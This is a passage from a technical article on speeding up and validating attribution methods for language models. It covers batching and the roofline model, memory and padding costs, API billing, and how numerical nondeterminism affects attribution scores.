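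Different masks don't depend on each other, though, so they can be fitted at the same time. In one experiment, Crabbé and van der Schaar fitted a mask for each of 50 possible shares and kept the best. Such fits can run together in 1,000 rounds instead of 50,000 consecutive steps. Finding the best mask took an average of 15.7 or 20.7 seconds, depending on the task. The model was a simple formula, so nearly all of that time must have gone to the optimisation.

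Extrmask has no share to choose, so it needs only one fit. It replaces hidden readings with the output of a small network that it trains along with the mask. If several examples share this network, each one influences the replacements for the others, so their scores are no longer independent.

The extra rounds don't reliably produce better scores. On the hospital data that Kim and colleagues used, Dynamask was worse than integrated gradients at finding both the most and the least important readings, while Extrmask was better at both.

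#### Sharing rounds between examples

Masks for 100 patients can go through the same 1,000 rounds. If the hardware has enough spare capacity, all 100 explanations finish in about the time of one. This cuts the average time per patient about a hundredfold, but a doctor who needs one explanation still waits for 1,000 rounds.

Batching examples together saves less time when some take much longer than others. ReAGent's searches on GPT-J took 364 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 972, so a few long searches could keep a mostly empty batch running. Starting new examples in the free places would avoid this.

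#### Moving the rounds into training

Training an explainer is sequential, but it happens only once. FastSHAP took 694 minutes to train for CIFAR-10 images, and then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes for the same 1,000. By these figures, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP, including training, after about 1,500 images.

Integrated gradients took 0.91 minutes per 1,000 images. FastSHAP would have to explain about 800,000 images to make up for its training time relative to integrated gradients, although the two methods measure different things. A trained explainer also has to be accurate on inputs it hasn't seen, and it has to be retrained for each new version of the model.

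### Reading the weights and doing the arithmetic

For each call, the processor reads the model's weights from memory and does arithmetic with them. The sequences in the call share one reading of the weights, but each adds its own arithmetic. Batching saves time as long as reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic.

The roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models, expresses this as a limit on speed:

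operations per second ≤ min(P, B × I)

Here P is the processor's peak arithmetic speed, B is the number of bytes it can read per second, and I is the number of operations it performs per byte. If each weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, a call with N tokens performs about N operations per byte of weights, so arithmetic becomes the limit when N is greater than P / B.

NVIDIA's preliminary figures for its Rubin GPU are 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision and 22 × 10¹² bytes per second. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold of 182 tokens. For the older B200, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists 2.25 × 10¹⁵ and 8 × 10¹², so its threshold is 281 tokens.

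#### One token or a long prompt

The table gives the shortest possible times on a Rubin GPU for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights take up 16 GB. The two kinds of work can overlap, so the minimum total time is the longer of the two times.

| Call | Reading weights | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Generate one token for 1 sequence | 0.73 ms | 0.004 ms |
| Generate one token for each of 32 sequences | 0.73 ms | 0.13 ms |
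| Score 1 altered prompt of 1,150 tokens | 0.73 ms | 4.6 ms |
| Score 20 altered prompts of 1,150 tokens | 0.73 ms | 92 ms |

Generating text one token at a time leaves the arithmetic units almost idle, so processing 32 sequences together takes only a little longer per step than processing one. The step takes longer because each sequence has its own key-value cache to read. With 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 entries, the cache for a 1,200-token sequence takes 157 MB. Reading 32 of these caches adds about 0.23 milliseconds to each step, so the batch generates text about 25 times, rather than 32 times, as fast as a single sequence.

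A single altered prompt is already six times longer than the threshold, so putting 20 of them in one call makes the call take 20 times longer and saves almost no time.

At peak speed, a Rubin GPU could process 250,000 prompt tokens per second with this model. Leave-one-out for the running example takes 24,200 tokens, so the GPU could compute at most about 10 explanations per second, or 5 if the software reaches half of peak speed. One explanation would take at least 97 milliseconds. Generating the 200-token response would take at least 145 milliseconds, so all 21 leave-one-out passes could take less time than generating the response.

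#### What measurements show

Measurements on an older H100 GPU show the same contrast. Luo and colleagues found that one generation step of Qwen2.5-7B took 6.70 milliseconds. They estimate that 6.68 milliseconds of this went to work done once per call, mostly reading weights. A step that processed a 7,142-token prompt took 158 milliseconds.

If time rises linearly between these two points, the 21 leave-one-out passes would take about 0.65 seconds as separate calls and 0.52 seconds as one call. This 1.3-fold speedup is better than the roofline predicts because the fixed work doesn't fully overlap with the arithmetic.

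Batching saves far more energy during generation. With 512-token prompts, one step used 2.66 joules for a single request and 9.15 joules for a batch of 256, so the energy per generated token fell about 74-fold.

The boundary between the two cases isn't sharp. *SPAD* (2025) found that memory speed starts to matter again for prompts of around 64 tokens, and that arithmetic limits generation when batches are large. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model left hardware partly idle on small batches of prompts.

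Large batches still help two kinds of attribution. The first is any attribution run on a small model, where fixed delays take up most of each call. Those delays probably explain the 42-fold gain from batching in AdaptiveDeltaXAI's sensor monitor. The second is leave-one-out with cached prefixes. If the response has 20 tokens, the run without the last sentence processes only those 20, far below the threshold, so it should share a call with other runs.

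### Memory limits

At two bytes per score, the output scores for 32 sequences of 1,200 tokens over a 150,000-token vocabulary take up 11.5 GB, or 1.9 GB if the software keeps only those for the 200 response tokens in each sequence. Converting the scores to four bytes for a more precise log-probability doubles both figures. The software can also process a few positions at a time and keep only the log-probability of each actual response token, which leaves 6,400 numbers for the whole batch.

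Gradient methods need much more memory than forward-only methods because they store intermediate values for the backward pass. If each of 32 layers stores the equivalent of 15 vectors of 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes per number, a 1,200-token sequence takes 4.7 GB. Running all 50 points of integrated gradients in one batch would take 236 GB, which exceeds the B200's 192 GB and would fill most of Rubin's 288 GB.

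One solution is to store only each layer's input and recompute the rest during the backward pass. This reduces the 236 GB to about 16 GB, plus the working memory for one layer, but adds roughly one forward pass per point.

It's usually better to run the points in smaller groups. Running ten at a time would need 47 GB and no recomputation. Each sequence is already long enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so five calls would take about as long as a single call with all the points. For long prompts, the memory limit on batch size adds little time.

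### Padding waste

Padding can make a batch slower than separate calls. Suppose four examples have 300, 500, 900 and 2,300 tokens. Padding them all to 2,300 gives 9,200 positions for 4,000 real tokens, so 57% of the positions are padding. All four examples are above the Rubin threshold, so the batch would take about 2.3 times as long as four separate calls.

Pairing the two shorter examples and the two longer ones lowers the total to 5,600 positions. *E-BATCH* (Silfa, Arnau and González, 2020) tested such grouping on recurrent networks for speech and translation. Grouping cut the share of calculations wasted on padding from nearly 40% to about 5%. Letting new sequences join the batch every few steps reduced the waste to below 1%.

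Uneven lengths can also leave parts of a processor idle, even when no padding is used. *PackInfer* (2026) gives an example in which some of a GPU's processing units were active for 36 times as many cycles as others because the context lengths in the batch varied so much.

When a batch contains altered copies of a single prompt, padding matters mainly if the runs reuse cached prefixes or if random masks remove different amounts of text.

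### Access limits and billing

Many commercial models are available only through an API. Zhao and Shan point out that an API may return probabilities but not give access to the weights. Without the weights, researchers cannot use gradient methods, attention scores or the patching of internal components.

Leave-one-out needs the log-probability of a response that the user supplies. Some interfaces may return log-probabilities only for tokens the model has just generated, which prevents teacher forcing. The user would then have to request one token at a time, which works only if the interface lists the probability of the required token. If the interface returns only text, the remaining option is to generate a new answer for each altered prompt and compare it with the original answer, as MExGen can do.

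Billing changes which savings matter. OpenAI and Anthropic charge by the token, according to Luo and colleagues, who count an output token as five input tokens to reflect those prices. By that measure, the 20 altered prompts in the running example compare as follows:

| What the interface allows | Requests | Equivalent input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a supplied response | 20 | 23,000 |
| Generates a new 200-token answer | 20 | 39,000 |
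| Scores one generated token per request | 4,000 | Over 4 million |

Even if the interface accepted all 20 prompts in one request, the total in the first row would still be 23,000 tokens. That total falls only if the method sends less text, for example by removing whole paragraphs before single sentences.

Token prices also don't match the resources that requests use. For one batch of eight requests, Luo and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate each request's fair share of the energy. A request with 4,157 prompt tokens and 124 output tokens had a fair share of 127 joules, but dividing the total by token count assigned it 356 joules. Most of the energy went to steps that generated text, and requests with long outputs took part in more of those steps. Attribution requests usually have long prompts and short outputs, so per-token prices may charge them for more than their fair share of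 the energy.

### How to report a speedup

Claims about speed can differ greatly even when the scores are the same. The table shows three ways to compute leave-one-out for the running example, with times estimated from the two H100 measurements above.

| Version | Model calls | Tokens processed | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response token at a time | 4,200 | 4.4 million | 122 seconds |
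| One call per prompt | 21 | 24,200 | 0.65 seconds |
| All prompts in one call | 1 | 24,200 | 0.52 seconds |

Someone who batches the prompts could report 4,200 times fewer calls or a 230-fold speedup over the first version. The speedup over the second version is 1.3-fold, and the number of tokens is unchanged. Nearly all of the 230-fold speedup comes from teacher forcing, which any leave-one-out program can use.

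A fair comparison should use an efficient version of the older method, one that uses teacher forcing, sums the targets where the method is linear, and runs at the batch size that suits it best.

The report should give the number of rounds, the number of tokens (including padding), the elapsed time and the peak memory, along with the model, hardware and numerical precision. It should list the time for one explanation separately from the number of explanations per hour, because sharing rounds between examples improves only the hourly number.

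Elapsed time alone is misleading if two methods use different amounts of hardware. Liu and colleagues ran models with fewer than 15 billion parameters on one GPU and larger ones on several, so they reported GPU-seconds, in which 10 seconds on four GPUs count as 40. They also reported the number of operations, which lets readers separate the savings in arithmetic from the effects of a particular machine.

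Timing results should list preparation time separately, as FastSHAP's results do. They should also give the number of explanations needed before the time saved equals the preparation time, which depends on the method used for comparison.

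## Checking fast scores against slow ones

Batching, prefix caching and summed gradients should reproduce the slow scores apart from rounding, so any larger difference points to a bug. Linear estimates, smaller models and sparse regression only approximate the slow scores, so some difference is expected. For these methods, we have to measure how large the differences are and check whether the fast scores miss an important source.

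### Testing an exact speedup

The test compares a sample of the fast results with a version that uses no batching, padding or cache:

1. Choose about 20 altered prompts at random. Add the shortest prompt, which needs the most padding, and the prompts without the first and last sentences, which reuse the least and the most of the cache.
2. Run each prompt separately, with the model in evaluation mode, and record the log-probability of every response token.
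3. Run the fast version on the same prompts and find the largest absolute difference.
4. Do all this in 32-bit precision first, where rounding errors are tiny and bugs stand out. Then repeat it in the precision used for real work.

Relative errors in log-probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a response has a log-probability of −180 with the full prompt and −180.04 without one sentence, so the sentence's score is 0.04. An error of 0.02 is about 0.01% of either log-probability, but it is half of the score.

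Nominally 32-bit arithmetic can also have less than 32-bit precision. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Numerical accuracy* (2021), some Nvidia processors have a faster mode that uses only the first 10 bits of each number's fraction. PyTorch turns this mode off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions, so the mode can affect a convolutional model of sensor data.

To check summed gradients, it is enough to differentiate five response tokens separately, add the results, and compare the total with the gradient that one backward pass from their sum gives.

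If the results don't match, the pattern of errors often shows the cause:

| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Errors grow with the amount of padding | The mask misses the padding, or the position numbers count it |
| Only runs with a reused prefix are wrong | The new tokens have the wrong position numbers |
| Scores change when other sequences in the batch change | Batch normalisation in training mode, or experts with limited capacity |
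| A response token has a non-zero gradient for an earlier target | The backward pass mixed several targets |
| The first run is right and later ones are wrong | A stale cache |

Token positions should skip padding but count a reused prefix. If the software puts 40 padding tokens at the start of a sequence, the first real token should still have position 0, not 40. After a reused prefix of 450 tokens, the next token should have position 450. If positions restart at 0 after the prefix, the model receives the text in a scrambled order.

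Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* that when experts have limited capacity, tokens from different sequences can compete for places. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and 120 are assigned to it, it leaves 20 unprocessed, and which 20 can depend on the rest of the batch. Altered copies of one prompt may be especially prone to this, because their tokens tend to be sent to the same experts.

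One test for such effects is to replace the other sequences in the batch with unrelated text, keeping the batch size and padded length fixed. In an ordinary transformer, the scores should stay exactly the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can change because of competition between tokens for limited places in each expert, or because each expert receives a different number of tokens, which can change the rounding. A difference that remains large in 32-bit precision suggests competition for places.

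In a causal model, the log-probability of response token 50 cannot depend on token 120. If the table of scores has a non-zero entry for that pair, the software has probably added the gradients of several targets together.

Generation modifies the cache in place, so each run needs its own copy, according to a reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to cache common instruction prompt*. For example, if the run without sentence 10 starts from a 450-token prefix and adds 700 tokens without using a copy, the next run starts with 1,150 tokens in the cache and attends to text from the previous prompt. Checking the cache's length before each run catches this error.

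### Why batch size changes the rounding

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The usual forward pass produces identical results each time if the whole batch is the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish, a common explanation for varying outputs, is not the main cause. In the post's test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and produced identical bits each time.

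The results vary because the GPU's routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. On a shared server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so the same request can give different results.

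Prefix caching can also change the order of summation. Suppose an attention kernel processes keys in blocks of 32, so that 128 uncached tokens need four blocks. If 80 of the 128 tokens are cached instead and the kernel handles them separately, it needs three blocks for those 80 and two for the other 48. The five partial sums may round differently from the four. Liu and colleagues observed small differences in the scores from their caching method, even though it is exact in theory.

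Adding a mask that blocks nothing can still change a model's outputs. *Refinement Symmetry in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding a mask of zeros switched the software to a different attention routine. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the logits changed on all eight test clips, by up to about 1.1%, while in 32-bit precision they stayed identical.

#### How large the differences are

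*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how changing the batch size among 4, 8 and 16 affected three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the typical change in internal activations at the last prompt token, and how often the models then generated different tokens. The float16 row omits Gemma, whose activations were too large for that format.

| Format | Change in activations | First generated token differs | 20th token differs |
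|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.5% to 1.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| float16 | 0.13% to 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| float32 | Below 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |

Float16 stores three more bits of each number's fraction than bfloat16, which explains why its noise was about 2³ = 8 times smaller.

With teacher forcing, the text stays fixed, so only the small numerical changes affect the scores. Methods that generate new answers are affected more, because one different token can change the rest of the answer. Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to the same prompt with Qwen3-235B, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

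With batch-invariant kernels, which always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. Generation was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test with a smaller model. These kernels make results repeatable, but they don't remove rounding error. To measure that error, *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) compares low-precision runs with a full 32-bit run on the same fixed text.

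Gradient scores can also vary between two runs of the same batch, because common versions of the backward pass for FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

### Re-feeding is not replaying

Some methods score a generated token by replacing it and regenerating the rest of the answer. They usually feed the earlier text back in as a new prompt and assume this restores the model's original state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) tested this assumption on school-level maths problems.

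The token's credit is the share of correct answers when the model continues from the original token, minus the share when it continues from the likeliest alternative. Matteson chose tokens where the model had been nearly undecided and estimated each one's credit in three passes:

1. Resume from the key-value cache left over from the original generation.
2. Do the same again, to measure how much the estimate varies anyway.
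3. Clear the cache and feed the text in again.

All three passes used the same random seeds. The table compares the second and third passes with the first for the main test, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four continuations per option. Changes to or from zero count as sign changes. The credit comparisons cover 636 tokens with non-zero credit in at least one pass. The overlap is the number of high-credit tokens selected in both passes, divided by the number selected in either.

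| Measure | Resumed again | Fed in again |
|---|---|---|
| Credit changes sign | 15.1% | 33.8% |
| Credit changes from positive to negative or the reverse | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Overlap in high-credit tokens | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Greedy text differs within 32 tokens | 7.9% | 22.8% |
| Change in first log-probability, 90th percentile | 0.0037 | 0.048 |

Across six configurations and three models, feeding the text in again changed the sign of a token's credit 14 to 28 percentage points more often than resuming did. Part of this gap comes from tokens that had non-zero credit only after the text was fed in again. Counting only tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass reduces the gap in the main test from 18.7 points to 11.7. The changes had no clear bias in either direction, so averages over many tokens should be fairly reliable, but selecting individual tokens is unreliable. With batch-invariant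 kernels, all three passes agreed exactly on 395 tokens.

Matteson's design can't separate the effect of rebuilding the cache from that of batching the requests differently. In *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, Lorup (2026) matched the tokens, positions, masks and batches, and still found that 166 of 200 continuations differed in bfloat16, while none differed in 32-bit precision. When Lorup swapped the two caches, the continuation followed the cache in all 67 diverging cases tested. Rebuilding the cache is therefore enough to change the output. Each method gave identical results every time it was repeated, so testing repeatability alone would not have revealed the problem.

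Using a cache can also change a model's output. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared cached generation with recomputing the whole text at every step. In float16, every pair of outputs differed somewhere, but in 32-bit precision the tokens matched.

### Which scores are above the noise

To estimate the noise, compute the same scores several times with different batch sizes. Repeating an identical batch usually isn't enough, because a repeatable forward pass makes the same rounding errors each time. Suppose four sentences get these leave-one-out scores:

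| Sentence | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 2.34 | 2.28 | 2.32 | 2.31 |
| B | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The squared differences between each score and its sentence's average add up to 0.0064. Each of the four sentences contributes three independent differences, so the estimated standard deviation is √(0.0064 / 12) = 0.023. A reasonable threshold for a score from one run is twice that, or about 0.046. Sentences A and B are clearly above it. C is below it in every run, and D is above it in only two.

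Averaging helps if the errors are independent. Khatri's results support independence, since the activations for batch sizes 4 and 16 differed by about as much as those for 4 and 8. The average of four runs has half the noise of a single run, which lowers the threshold to 0.023. D's average of −0.04 now exceeds the threshold in magnitude, while C's is still indistinguishable from zero.

The threshold should be higher when there are many sources, because at two standard deviations about 5% of sources with no effect would pass by chance, or 50 out of 1,000. An error in the run on the full prompt also shifts every score by the same amount, so several small scores can pass the threshold at once.

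### Testing an approximation

An approximation needs a reference that measures the same quantity. ContextCite's weights, for example, shouldn't match leave-one-out scores when sources are redundant.

| Speedup | Compare with | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate | Real removals or patches | A flat slope or cancelling effects hide an important source |
| Smaller model | The large model's exact scores on a sample of examples | The large model relies on a source that the small one ignores |
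| Sparse regression | Outputs on new masks, and a second fit to different masks | The penalty removes a weak source or picks the wrong one of two similar sources |

If possible, it is best to compute the slow scores for every source in 50 to 100 randomly chosen examples. When there are too many sources for that, checking only the top candidates, as in AtP*'s verification step, misses important sources that the fast estimate ranked too low. Checking a random sample of the rest gives only weak evidence that none were missed. If 50 sources sampled from 1,000 low-ranked ones all turn out to be unimportant, up to about 6% of the rest could still matter, at 95% confidence.

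#### One example, several measures

Suppose that a prompt has 20 sentences whose effects simply add up, and that the fast method confuses sentences 2 and 3:

| Sentence | Slow score | Fast score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 to 20 | 0 | 0 |

Common measures give very different impressions of the fast scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Completeness error | 0% |
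| Correlation | 0.96 |
| Rank correlation | 0.50 |
| Recall of the two important sentences | 50% |
| Fall in log-probability after removing the top two | 10 instead of 12 |

**Completeness error** is the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in the target from the baseline, divided by the size of that change:

error = |Σᵢ scoreᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

Here both the sum and the actual change are 12, so the error is zero, even though sentence 3 was given the credit that belongs to sentence 2. Giving every sentence a score of 0.6 would also produce an error of zero. A correct total therefore doesn't guarantee that the individual scores are faithful. The measure also doesn't apply to leave-one-out, whose scores need not add up to the total change.

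Correlation is high because sentence 1 dominates the calculation. Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the scores and does better in this example, but it can fail too. If a fast method puts the most important of 100 sources last and orders the rest correctly, the rank correlation is still 0.94. Rank correlation can also be low mainly because most sources have almost no effect, as with Dual Path Attribution's scores for attention heads.

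**Recall of the top sources** is the share of important sources that the fast method also ranks near the top. It is often the most useful measure when a reader will look at only a few sources. AttriBoT's 8-billion-parameter proxy, for example, correlated highly with the large model but missed some outlying sources. A source should count as important only if its score is well above the noise. If only two sources matter, the other three in the top five are arbitrary, so recall of the top five is partly arbitrary too.

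Averages across examples can hide failures as well. Khatri trained small classifiers on models' activations and compared their decisions between runs. At the 20th generated token, 2.76% of decisions changed, but accuracy changed by an average of only 0.31 percentage points because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. A report on an approximation should therefore include the worst examples and the share of examples with a missed source, along with the average.

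#### Deletion tests

Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring sources first, don't need slow scores, so they also work on long inputs. In the example, removing the fast method's top two sentences lowers the log-probability by 10, while removing the slow method's top two lowers it by 12. Removing two random sentences would lower it by 1.2 on average, which is a useful baseline.

The reverse test is a quick way to look for missed sources. It keeps the sources that the fast method ranks highest, removes all the others together and runs the model once. Here this removes sentence 2 and lowers the log-probability by 2, although the fast scores predict no change. A small change is less conclusive, because two missed sources with opposite effects could cancel, or a missed source could repeat information still in the prompt.
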